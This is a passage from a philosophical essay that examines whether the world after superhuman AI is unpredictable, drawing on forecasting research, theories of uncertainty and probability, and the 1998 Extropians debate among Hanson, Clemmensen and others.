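These cases show that people can understand some ideas that come from systems that outperform every human being. But the cases are favourable ones, because chess, Go and mathematics have fixed rules and people had spent centuries developing concepts for them before machines surpassed them. The researchers could also inspect the programs and choose what to teach.

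A mind that surpassed people in nearly all cognitive work might be a far better teacher than a set of chess puzzles. It might also be good at convincing people that they understood something when they didn't. A chess player discovers such a mistake by losing, and a mathematician can check a proof with Lean. People have no comparable test for a superhuman mind's explanation of why its plan for an economy will work.

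## How does this unpredictability differ from ordinary forecasting uncertainty?

Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, or what a share in a particular company will cost. If the world after superhuman intelligence is unpredictable only in this way, Vinge's claim adds little to what everyone already accepts. But kinds of uncertainty differ in what people don't know and whether they could find it out.

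### Known and unknown odds

Sometimes people know the odds but not the result, as when they roll a fair die. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, David Wood, who chairs the group London Futurists, gives the example of a terrorist who connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Anyone can predict that the explosion will be devastating, but not when it will happen.

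Suppose the trigger is a single atom of caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years. The chance that the bomb explodes within a year is about 2.3%. Within ten years it is 21%, and within a century 90%. If the bomb hasn't exploded after 30 years, the chance for the following year is still 2.3%, because atoms don't age. Watching the atom more closely won't help predict when it will decay, because according to standard quantum theory there is nothing more to find out.

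Wood defines the singularity partly by outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee", and he uses the bomb to show that people can still expect the changes to be profound. The example shows that someone can be unsure about one thing and confident about another. But people know what a nuclear explosion does because they have seen one, and nobody has seen what superhuman minds do. Vinge's position in 1993 was almost the reverse of the one in Wood's example, since he was willing to give dates but had only analogies for what would follow.

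Most events don't have odds as exact as an atom's. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people can calculate or measure the odds and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't. Economists now call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. An insurer can use records of thousands of similar houses to estimate how many in a city will burn down next year, but someone starting a new kind of business has no such records. In 1937, John Maynard Keynes wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time.

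More data can turn Knightian uncertainty into known odds if similar cases keep happening. Otherwise, people can at most offer personal probabilities, with no agreed way to settle their differences. The first superhuman mind would involve Knightian uncertainty, but that doesn't set it apart, because the first heart transplant and the first use of an atomic bomb did too.

### Chaos

Chaos makes prediction difficult even when nothing is random and people know all the relevant laws. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of today's weather is wrong by 1%, and the error doubles every two days. The error is 4% after four days, 64% after twelve and 100% after about 13, when the forecast is no better than a guess based on past weather for that season.

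If better instruments halve the first error to 0.5%, the forecast lasts about 15 days instead of 13. Each further halving adds only two days. To make the forecast last twice as long, the forecaster would have to reduce the first error a hundredfold, to 0.01%.

Forecasters can still give probabilities. Weather services run their models many times from slightly different starting points, and if it rains in 35 of 50 runs, they can put the chance of rain at about 70%. Many general patterns also remain predictable in a chaotic system. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Madrid on 1 August next year, but August there will almost certainly be hotter than January.

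The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described something similar in an 1873 essay that Transpolitica quotes. He used the term "singular points" for situations in which influences too small for people to detect have very large results, such as "the little spark which kindles the great forest". He wrote that prediction becomes impossible when someone is balanced on a watershed between two valleys. But that person still knows they will end up in one of the two valleys, and may have a map of both.

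Small accidents may well determine who builds the first superhuman mind, and therefore its goals. Human history already contains such accidents. In 1914 a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo led Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car to stop near the man who then shot him.

### Doubtful models and missing possibilities

Forecasters may also be unsure which model to use. Suppose one model gives a river a 2% chance of flooding in the next decade and another gives it 40%. An engineer who thinks the first model has a 70% chance of being right, and the second 30%, can combine them into an estimate of about 13% (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%). More data will help the engineer choose between the models if they disagree about something that can soon be observed. It helps much less if they agree until just before the flood, as the growth models with and without a ceiling did for most of their early history.

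This method works only if one of the models on the list is roughly right. Unawareness means not having thought of a possibility at all. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled a new refrigerant, one of the chlorofluorocarbons, and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither very poisonous nor flammable. It hadn't occurred to anyone at the time that such gases might damage the ozone layer, so nobody had judged how likely that was. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger in 1974.

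People can put a probability on "something I haven't thought of", sometimes based on data. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, published a method for this in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Turing. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and eight belong to species caught only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species new to the collection is then about 8%.

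Good's method does not predict what the new butterfly will look like, and it assumes that the naturalist keeps collecting in the same countryside. A record of past surprises could similarly suggest how often to expect new ones in an ordinary decade, but that estimate would be unreliable for a period in which superhuman minds were producing the surprises.

The table adds Vingean uncertainty, which is about what a more capable agent will do.

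| Kind of uncertainty | What people don't know | Does more data help? | Can people give probabilities? | Is the outcome as uncertain as the path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds | Which of the listed results will happen | No, once they know the odds | Yes, exactly | For one trial, often; over many trials, no, because averages are predictable |
| Knightian uncertainty | The odds themselves | Yes, if similar cases keep happening | Only as personal judgements | Often |
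| Chaos | Tiny details of the starting point | A little, with rapidly falling returns | Yes, from repeated simulations | No, long-run averages are often predictable |
| Doubt about models | Which model is right | Yes, if the models disagree about something observable | Yes, by weighting the models | Not if the models agree about the outcome |
| Unawareness | Some of the possibilities | Yes, but people may not know what to look for | Only for "something else" as a whole | Often, because the outcome itself may be missing from the list |
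| Vingean uncertainty | The actions of a more capable agent | Yes, if it reveals the agent's goal and abilities | Yes, for the result, if they know the goal | No, the result may be nearly certain |

Only Vingean uncertainty requires an agent more capable than the forecaster, and anyone who plays chess against a phone already faces it. Unawareness can arise without such an agent, but a superhuman mind would probably make it much worse by finding options that people had never considered. Someone who knows what the mind wants may therefore confidently predict the wrong result, because they never thought of an option the mind would prefer.

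### Popper and tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that people could never have predicted the course of history, with or without superhuman minds. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked what he called historicism, the view that the social sciences should find the laws or patterns of history and use them to foretell its future. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

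1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper had developed most of the book's arguments by 1935, but he thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. He regarded this later argument as a refutation that holds "for strictly logical reasons", a phrase that *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes from the preface.

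Popper's reason for the second premise was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Anyone who had set out the theory of relativity in full in 1890 would have discovered it then rather than predicted it. Popper extended this to machines and whole societies, arguing that no predictor can work out its own future results scientifically, because by the time it has worked them out they are no longer in the future. Deutsch makes a similar argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

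Popper's argument applies to every age. According to an article on Mises Wire, it doesn't mention Marxist doctrine, although Marxism was one of Popper's targets, and is meant to refute any attempt to predict the course of history. It would also apply to superhuman minds, since they couldn't foresee their own discoveries. If this were the only reason the future is unpredictable, superhuman intelligence would add no new kind of unpredictability.

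But the premises support only a narrower conclusion, that people can't predict the parts of history that depend on discoveries nobody has made. Popper accepted this, and said that economists, for example, could still predict what will happen under stated conditions. People can also sometimes predict what discoveries will achieve without knowing what they will be. In 1965, Gordon Moore forecast the growth in the number of components on a computer chip without knowing all the techniques engineers would use.

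By this argument, a period is unpredictable to the extent that new knowledge affects it. Ignoring future inventions would have made a forecast in 1300 of village life in 1330 only slightly less accurate, but a forecast in 1900 of city life in 1930 would have missed the effects of cars, radio and aircraft. If superhuman minds made a century's discoveries in a year, a forecast for next year might be as unreliable as one for the next century is now, which would be a very large difference from ordinary uncertainty, but only one of degree.

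Popper argued that predictors can't foresee their own discoveries, but his argument allows them to foresee someone else's. Parents can often predict what a child will learn next year because they already know it. A superhuman mind might similarly foresee much of what people would discover, while people could not foresee its discoveries in the same detail. This would change the situation Popper described, because no group of people has so far been permanently in the child's position.

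### Is the stock market a singularity?

The computer scientist Nick Szabo, who designed a forerunner of Bitcoin, has argued that unpredictability is far too common to define a singularity. If a singularity is a point past which people can't predict, he wrote, then the stock market is always one, and so are most aspects of the weather. Futurists have a poor record, so he asked what would be new about an unpredictable future. He pointed out that few people in the 1440s imagined a society in which most people could read, and few in the early 1950s foresaw life after the sexual revolution.

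Szabo is right that surprises alone don't make a singularity, but the stock market is unpredictable only in some respects. Prices already reflect most of what traders know, so nobody can reliably say whether the market will rise tomorrow. Its general behaviour is much more regular. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, usually moves about 1% a day or less. Between 1957 and 2025 it fell more than 10% in one day only twice, in October 1987 and March 2020. Investors also assume that traders will still want money next year and that courts will still enforce contracts.

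The best reply to Szabo is that forecasters normally assume human minds, motives and institutions will stay roughly the same. They rarely state this assumption, because it has never badly failed them. Mass literacy and the sexual revolution changed how people lived, but people before and after had the same kind of brain, cared about status and their children, and lived in families and states. A superhuman mind need not share any of these concerns. If such minds made the important decisions, the assumption behind nearly every social forecast would fail.

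Wood's example of the bomb relies on the same assumption. He is confident that the explosion would provoke anguished discussion on social media, but he is not confident about what legislators would do in response. He can be confident about the discussion because he knows how people react to disasters.

This reply helps to explain what Vinge might have meant by "qualitatively less understandable". Forecasters would face bigger changes in things that had always varied, and they would also lose human motives as a constant. How much they lost would depend on who was in charge. If superhuman minds worked for people and people still set the goals, human motives would remain a useful guide for some time. The reply gives less support to the strong unknowability claim, because some forecasts, such as the date of the next eclipse, never depended on human motives.

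### How quickly ordinary forecasts lose accuracy

There is little evidence about how well people forecast more than a decade ahead. Muehlhauser (2019) searched on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was difficult to learn much from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, with no explanation of what would count as one. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and researchers usually had no simple rival method to compare the forecasts with. Some precise forecasts did turn out well, such as a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion for the world's population in 2000, which was within about 3% of the true figure. But, as Muehlhauser points out, people can always list successes or failures to support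 their view of whether long-range forecasting works.

Better evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament about world events in which most questions closed within six months. According to notes to the review for Open Philanthropy, ordinary participants did about as well as chance on questions with roughly 375 days left. The best participants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, did substantially better than chance at that range, and about as well as they did at 125 days.

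In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts one or two years ahead, and by about 16 points for longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy had declined "toward chance five years out", which is true but makes the drop sound steeper than it was.

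Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, extended the evidence to 25 years. In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 forecasters estimated the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for secessions and border changes. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts.

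The researchers used the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers compared people with a rule that used the average rate at which change actually occurred as its probability for every case. Nobody could have known that rate at the time.

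| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear powers: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear powers: average-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: average-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Even at 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score was half that of the rule. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to the rest. Border specialists did no better than anyone else, and at 25 years everyone did only slightly better than the rule. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

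This is good evidence that some long-range forecasting is possible, but it probably makes forecasters look better than they usually are. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and Tetlock and colleagues describe the period as placid. The nuclear result also depends on only three countries that changed status, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

Even specialist knowledge seems to make little difference to forecasts over long enough periods. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, compared with 13% for the others. The two groups gave almost the same figures for longer periods, 29% and 30% for the next 50 years and 40% and 42% for the next century.

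Ordinary forecasts get gradually worse the further ahead they look, at a rate that depends on the subject. If superhuman minds only made history run ten times as fast, forecasters might be as accurate about the next two and a half years as they now are about the next 25. Planning would be much harder, but forecasters would face the same kind of uncertainty as they do now, only sooner.

The successful nuclear forecasts also relied on people staying much the same. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare their weapons, that sanctions were too weak to overcome nationalist passions, and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues attribute such forecasts to regional knowledge and more general knowledge of game theory, nuclear engineering and human nature. Understanding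 nationalist passions would help a forecaster much less if a mind without them made the decisions.

The researchers also calculated how the scores would have changed if a nuclear war had begun between 1997 and 2007. The nuclear specialists would have done worse than the others on the questions about war (0.85 against 0.73, where higher is worse), because they had thought war less likely. Forecasters who do well in calm times may therefore not be accurate through a great upheaval.

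But the paper also gives a reply to people who would ignore such records altogether, which is that they would have to be certain that an abrupt break had left nothing to learn from the past. Defenders of the strong unknowability claim need something close to that certainty, and the forecasting evidence does not provide it.

### When no single probability seems justified

Some philosophers think we shouldn't assign a single probability when uncertainty is very deep. Anthony DiGiovanni defends this view in *Should you go with your best guess?*. He asks whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe for humanity less likely. A pause might give safety researchers more time, or it might let less careful developers catch up. Even after much thought, someone may be unable to say that either result is more likely, or that the two are equally likely. DiGiovanni thinks it can be rational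 to remain undecided.

He represents such a belief by a set of probabilities instead of one. Suppose someone can justify saying only that a plan's chance of doing good, p, is between 40% and 65%. The plan gains 10 points if it does good and loses 10 if it does harm, so its expected value is 20p − 10, which ranges from −2 to +3. Doing nothing scores 0. DiGiovanni starts from a rule called maximality, under which people should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value for every probability in the set. The rule therefore ranks neither the plan nor doing nothing above the other.

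This differs from being indifferent between them. If the plan came with a guaranteed bonus of half a point, its expected value would range from −1.5 to +3.5, and the rule still wouldn't settle the choice. Someone who had put the chance at exactly 50% would have been indifferent without the bonus, and even the smallest bonus would have made them prefer the plan. Being unable to settle the choice also differs from ordinary doubt about models, since the engineer with two models of a river could weight them to get a single figure.

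DiGiovanni argues against weighting the whole range equally and using the average, because equal weights often depend on how someone describes the problem. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long. There is no stated reason to weight lengths equally rather than face areas or volumes. The chance that a cube's side is shorter than half a metre is ½ with equal weights for length, ¼ for face area and ⅛ for volume.

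Others object that forecasters who give precise probabilities have beaten chance in world politics, where considerations also conflict. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has shown similar skill in predicting how today's actions will affect a world with superintelligence. That is true, but every forecast, even one for next year, goes somewhat beyond the forecaster's record. The evidence may get weaker as the situation becomes less familiar, without a best guess ever becoming worthless.

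The maximality rule can also seem far too permissive. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compared a charity that provides mosquito nets with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets save lives, but the resulting population growth would affect natural resources, wild animals and technology, and nobody can work out the overall effect. The rule may therefore fail to rank the nets above the wishes. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject imprecise beliefs. DiGiovanni instead blames the attempt to count every consequence for everyone, however distant. The rule gives sensible answers for more limited aims. For example, staying on the pavement is safer than wandering blindly into the road under any plausible probabilities.

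In later essays DiGiovanni has made unawareness central to his case, because people can't weigh consequences that haven't occurred to them. Critics reply that this would undermine everyday decisions too. A driver can't list every way in which a bridge might collapse, but still has good reason to cross it. That reason comes partly from engineers' understanding of bridges, although engineers can't account for what they haven't thought of either. Mostly it comes from the millions of cars that have crossed similar bridges safely. Nobody has a comparable record of living with superhuman minds, so unawareness is a more serious problem in predicting what they would bring about.

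Even so, imprecise probabilities don't make the future unknowable. An estimate that a city has a 40% to 65% chance of surviving a war is imprecise, but it gives residents enough reason to prepare to leave.

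## Does "absolutely unpredictable" mean anything?

A rough estimate can still guide a decision, but under the strong unknowability claim, people can't make even a rough estimate. In Yudkowsky's wording, the future after superhuman intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". Several critics have asked what that could mean.

In his comment for the 1998 symposium, Michael Nielsen took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that people can predict an event without being certain of it. He defined an event as predictable to the extent that we need not give every possible outcome the same probability. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be sure who would win, but there was good reason to give Bill Clinton a much better chance than Bob Dole.

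Predictability then comes in degrees. If a superhuman mind could do any of four things, and someone has good reason to put the chances at 28%, 24%, 24% and 24%, its choice is slightly predictable. The choice is absolutely unpredictable only if nobody has a good reason to move any of the figures away from 25%. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that everything that might follow superhuman machines is absolutely unpredictable, though he expected forecasts to become much less reliable.

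Oddly, one roll of a fair die is absolutely unpredictable by his definition, because each face has a chance of 1/6. But people know a lot about dice, which is how they know the chances are equal. The strong claim is about people who know nothing relevant, and equal probabilities may not describe their uncertainty.

### Clemmensen's claim and Hanson's question

In July 1998, less than two months before the symposium's public discussion, Dan Clemmensen told the Extropians list that nobody could assign a probability to any action of a superintelligence unless the laws of physics ruled it out. Hanson replied that this was clearly false if taken literally, and asked what Clemmensen meant.

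Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, agreed that the claim was false, since he could assign any probability he liked between 0 and 1. He meant that he could think of "no reasonable way to defend any particular choice." He listed seven possible motives for a superintelligence and an action for each. One that wanted more intelligence might rebuild the solar system as a computer. One that wanted to die would shut itself down. One that thought humanity wonderful as it was might hide and stop anyone from building another. He argued that nobody could complete this list or find a rational method for weighing its items.

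Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole, but that other people could. He asked whether Clemmensen meant anything more than that he had not yet thought of a method he liked.

The history of that calculation supports Hanson's argument. Until Stephen Hawking published it in 1974, most physicists believed black holes gave off nothing. Hawking's formula gives a black hole as heavy as the sun a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. A physicist who said in 1970 that nobody could ever calculate that temperature would have been proved wrong within four years.

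Clemmensen answered that he could look up the temperature of a black hole or ask an expert, and then check the result, but that there was no literature on what motivates a superintelligence and there were no experts. He was right, so forecasters can't borrow a finished theory. But he was describing a difference in the two fields' "level of development" in 1998, which doesn't limit what people could learn. Bostrom made this distinction in his symposium comment, where he wrote that unpredictability is the claim that we don't know much about the world after the singularity and also "that such knowledge cannot be had."

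Clemmensen needed a further argument to show that people could never have such knowledge. He suggested that a superintelligence's motives would exceed ours in complexity as much as ours exceed an ant's. Hanson thought that intelligence changes a creature's tactics far more than its basic purposes. By this stage they were disagreeing about minds, and both seemed to know what the claim meant.

Some of the others on the list expected too much of prediction. Eugene Leitl, who sided with Clemmensen, argued that a superintelligence might sometimes behave in intrinsically unpredictable ways, and that nobody could be certain what would happen. Hanson replied that people can predict such systems, though imperfectly. Adding random noise to almost any theory makes it consistent with almost any outcome, but a better theory may give the actual outcome a higher probability.

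### Why equal probabilities do not express ignorance

Clemmensen described his own view of the physically possible futures as a "uniform probability distribution", which gives every possibility the same weight. Nielsen's definition of "absolutely unpredictable" requires the same thing. But the weights depend on how someone divides up the possibilities.

Suppose a superhuman mind will either leave people alone or interfere with them, and we give each outcome a probability of 1/2. If we then split interference into ruling people, helping them without ruling them, and killing them, there are four outcomes. Giving each a probability of 1/4 raises the chance of interference from 1/2 to 3/4, even though we have learned nothing new.

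The same thing happens with Clemmensen's list. The superintelligence destroys itself in two of his seven scenarios, so weighting them equally gives this a chance of 2/7, or about 29%. If he had thought of only one of the two, the chance would have been 1/6, or about 17%. Someone who just asked whether the superintelligence would destroy itself, yes or no, would have got 50%.

Keynes published an example of this problem in 1921. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. If we give each place an equal probability, France gets 1/3, but if we combine Ireland and Great Britain as "the British Isles", France gets 1/2. The philosopher of science John Norton, who discusses this example, argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) that we can properly use equal probabilities only when we know enough to identify the right way to divide up the outcomes.

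One remedy is to divide the outcomes as finely as possible and give the smallest pieces equal weights. But there may be no smallest pieces. Norton's *Problems for Probability* shows this with the colours of light, since any range of colours can be divided further. Equal weights over wavelengths then give different probabilities from equal weights over frequencies, as happened with the lengths and volumes of van Fraassen's cubes.

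Even a complete list of the smallest pieces may not help. Suppose a superhuman mind's first message will be 1,000 letters long, and a forecaster gives every string of 1,000 letters the same probability. Almost all such strings are gibberish, so the forecaster, despite claiming to know nothing, is practically certain that the message will be gibberish.

Norton's solution is to represent complete ignorance with a single value, "ignorance", instead of a probability distribution. Every logically possible outcome gets this value, and so does any combination of outcomes short of all of them. "France", "the British Isles" and "not France" all get it, so splitting or merging outcomes doesn't change the value.

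The best way to defend the strong claim against the objection about equal probabilities is to say that no evidence supports any outcome over any other, while refusing to assign probabilities. This makes the claim coherent but very hard to believe. It implies, for example, that we have no more reason to expect that a superhuman mind won't carve "hello" into the moon next Tuesday than that it will.

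### Whether the claim undermines itself

People who say that nothing about this future is predictable often also predict that it will be radically strange. The July emails contain several examples. Clemmensen wrote that a superintelligence would control its own motives and was by no means certain, "or even likely", to keep those it had inherited from people. He then added, with a smiley, that by his own rules he could assign no probability to this. Leitl (1998), while dismissing Hanson's questions about the year 2098, remarked that people would certainly have molecular circuitry by then. He then asked himself, "Was this a forecast?", and told everyone to forget it.

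These slips don't show that the strong claim contradicts itself. "I have no idea what is in this box" can be true because it describes only the speaker's knowledge, not the contents of the box. A careful defender could make the same kind of statement about the future without claiming anything else about it.

But the defender would then have to give up the usual argument for the claim, which is that superhuman minds will control events and we can't foresee what such minds will do, so we can't foresee events. The first step is a prediction about the world after superhuman intelligence, and not an obvious one. Nielsen doubted that very intelligent machines would necessarily take control, noting that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. If the conclusion were true, nobody could know that superhuman minds will control events.

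A more modest position is that people can foresee that the future will be very different from the present, but not how it will differ. This is like knowing only that a friend has changed their seven-digit telephone number. That rules out just one of ten million possible numbers, but it is the one you would have dialled. Likewise, people who learned that the world of 2060 would be nothing like today's would have reason to change any plan that assumed otherwise. The modest position is consistent, but anyone who holds it has given up the strong claim that nothing useful can be predicted.

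### Horizons that move

Whether something is unpredictable also depends on who is trying to predict it. A face-down card is unpredictable only to players who haven't seen it. Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because it implies an observer. He thought such a horizon could be entered at many points and kept moving. He added that for most people the future was already about as confusing as it would ever be.

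Michael Lorrey (1998) developed this idea further in a September reply to Hanson, calling the singularity "the horizon of any man's vision of the future". He argued that nobody will ever reach it, because the horizon recedes as people become more intelligent and can imagine more advanced societies. He thought internet users were already beyond the horizon of some people alive in 1998.

A horizon at sea does behave like this. Someone standing on a beach can see about five kilometres, and someone 30 metres up a mast about 20. But an island beyond the horizon stays where it is. Similarly, den Otter (1998), another subscriber, replied to Lorrey that if the singularity is the arrival of superintelligence, it is a real event at a fixed time, perhaps 30 years away. He also rejected the comparison with people who don't use the internet, because they belong to the same species as those who do, whereas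 a superintelligence would be completely alien.

Vinge accepted part of Lorrey's point. In the emails of Finney and colleagues, he agreed that a person who became more than human would be right to see the change as a horizon. He even saw an advantage in the word "horizon", since it implies that change continues. But he kept "singularity" because he expected a change too large for ordinary humans to adapt to.

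Both sides can be right, because an event may have a fixed date even if how well it can be foreseen depends on who is predicting it. A superhuman mind might foresee much of what its successors will do, so "absolutely" is wrong if it means "to anyone at all". The word is acceptable if the claim is only about people of ordinary human intelligence, as the strong claim is.

Lorrey's argument is still a problem for anyone who thinks people can never learn more about this future. Hanson had written in July that we know more about the year 2098 than people did in 1898, and will know still more in ten years, so he saw no cliff beyond which we know nothing. Clemmensen replied that the only relevant thing people had learned since 1898 was that a singularity would probably happen before 2098. Even so, people would have learned something very important about that future.

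### Whether it has already happened

If a singularity is any change that earlier people could not have foreseen or understood, history may contain several. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying that one version, in which people and their machines gradually merge into a larger mind, had happened centuries ago.

Damien Sullivan, who saw large companies as superhuman minds of a sort, developed this idea in the September emails. He argued that language, writing, money and law let people combine into firms and governments that can take on a huge variety of tasks. American companies and factories, for instance, joined together to send astronauts to the moon, then turned to other work when the programme became too expensive. A chief executive is only human but makes decisions based on "superhuman levels of prior processing". Sullivan concluded that, as far as superhuman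 beings and achievements go, the singularity had already happened. Connecting brains directly would transform individual lives, but he expected the larger process to go on much as before.

One can reply that a firm is not a superhuman mind in the required sense, because it surpasses any individual at building aircraft but not at nearly all cognitive work. Even a very large group can lose to one person. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against tens of thousands of people, who voted on their moves with advice from strong young players. Firms also consist of people, so human motives remain a good guide to much of what they do. The same reply works against Szabo's complaint that the stock market would count as a singularity.

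Sullivan's comparison is awkward for the strong claim whether or not someone accepts this reply. If firms and markets count as superhuman minds, the strong claim is false, because people successfully predict many things about a world that contains them. If they don't count, the comparison doesn't refute the claim, but its defenders can't use earlier surprises, such as the industrial revolution, as examples of what they mean, and they need to explain what would make the next surprise different.

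Sullivan allowed that if a singularity only means that a science-fiction writer can no longer imagine stories, then people dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" would count as one, even if an economist noticed only a modest rise in national income.

### Definition or hypothesis

One can avoid all these objections by defining posthumans as unpredictable. Leitl did this when he called posthumans "gods" and said that gods were by definition incomprehensible to us. He said that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson replied that there is a vast range of possibilities between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. He also asked why anyone should believe that gods, as Leitl defined them, would ever exist.

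Hanson's second point applies to every definition of this kind. Suppose engineers build machines in 2040 that surpass people at everything, and people forecast the following decade fairly well. If unpredictability is part of the definition, no singularity has occurred. Bostrom raised such a case in the symposium and asked whether we should say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had misunderstood its nature. He called this a purely verbal question, but he thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability a defining feature, because this tended to create a mental block.

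Yudkowsky similarly complained in his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that many definitions of the singularity lack separate premises and conclusions. He wrote that a thesis needs "an internal structure of argument". One of these definitions, from an old Extropian FAQ, was the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow down. Yudkowsky asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what would follow from it.

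The strong claim, as he stated it, passes this test because it rests on the premise that predicting a mind requires matching its intelligence. The chess example shows how weak that argument is, which it could not do if the argument were meaningless.

### A version that people could test

Hanson told Leitl that the further in the future an event is, the harder it is to predict, whatever the dates. To support the strong claim, he said, Leitl would have to show that there is a special time, and that events after it are harder to predict from before it than distance in time alone would explain.

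Hanson also suggested how to measure this. He asked Leitl whether forecasts about 2098 made in 1998 would be no more accurate than forecasts made in 1898, and Leitl answered, "Essentially, yes." Hanson then proposed six quantities that someone in 1898 could have estimated about their own descendants in 2098, including their number, typical weight, age at death and most common religion. A forecast is better if it gives more probability to what actually happens, even if it rules nothing out.

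A simple version would use yes-or-no questions about the world ten years after superhuman intelligence appears. People would record their probabilities in advance, and someone would later calculate their Brier scores, where lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, which would be the baseline. If the strong claim is true, nobody should score below 0.25 except by luck.

| Probability given to the favoured answer | How often that answer is right | Average Brier score |
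|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any | 0.25 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.41 |

A forecaster can know something and still score poorly. The forecaster who is right 60% of the time loses the whole advantage of that knowledge by being overconfident and answering 70%. Answering 60% would have lowered the score to 0.24.

A poor score would also not show that superhuman minds were responsible. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they expected to see by 2000. According to Open Philanthropy, they seem to have thought that 90 to 95% of the forecasts would come true, and about 45% did. Their Brier score would be between 0.45 and 0.50, far worse than the baseline, although people were in charge throughout. A fair test would therefore also need equally long-range forecasts about a period without superhuman minds.

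The choice of questions matters too. Anyone could beat the baseline by answering "almost certainly not" when asked whether exactly 4,812 people will be alive. A defender of the strong claim could reasonably call this a trick, but would have to explain how they knew the answer was so likely to be no. It would be better to use questions for which both sides agreed beforehand that 50% was a sensible starting point.

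In a different objection to Hanson's questions, Leitl argued that "distance", "death" and "religion" might no longer mean anything by 2098, in which case nobody could score the answers. But forecasters could also estimate the chance that each question would still make sense. If most of the questions turned out to be meaningless and nobody had predicted it, that would be good evidence for Vinge's view.

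Some forecasts might come true for the wrong reason. Clemmensen imagined a superintelligence that admired Mark Twain and chose to bring about his vision of the future. Twain would have been right without knowing anything about superintelligence. Asking many questions reduces the influence of luck, but only if the answers are fairly independent. Someone who guesses at random has about a 3% chance of getting at least 60 out of 100 independent yes-or-no questions right. If the answers depended on just ten facts, with ten questions to each, the chance would be about 38%.

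Nobody can run the test in advance, because a Brier score requires outcomes. Every forecast scored so far is about a world in which humans made the decisions, and the strong claim is that experience of that world will stop being a guide. Scoring might be impossible even afterwards, because if the forecasters who expected human extinction were right, nobody would be left to do it.

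## What can be predicted about a world with superhuman minds?

Nobody can check forecasts about superhuman minds against what happens yet, but people can examine the reasoning behind them. Most forecasts rely on the limits that physics and mathematics place on every mind, the goals the new minds will have, the means that almost any goal requires, or the effects of competition.

### Things that no mind can do

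Michael Nielsen, who thought predictability came in degrees, suggested in his 1998 symposium comment that forecasters could at least rule out some possibilities. His first example was faster-than-light communication. Under special relativity, observers who move relative to one another can disagree about the order of distant events, so some would see a faster-than-light signal arrive before it left. If the reply were relayed through a moving observer, the sender could receive it before asking the question. Nobody has ever seen this happen, so Nielsen thought faster-than-light communication was very likely impossible.

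The nearest star to the sun is about 4.2 light years away, so sending a message there and getting an answer would take at least 8.4 years, however intelligent the sender is. The speed of light also limits communication within a single mind. Light needs about 0.067 seconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, the distance along the earth's surface to the opposite side of the planet. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, this would feel like 18.5 hours. If such a mind spread across the planet, its distant parts would have to do most of their thinking separately.

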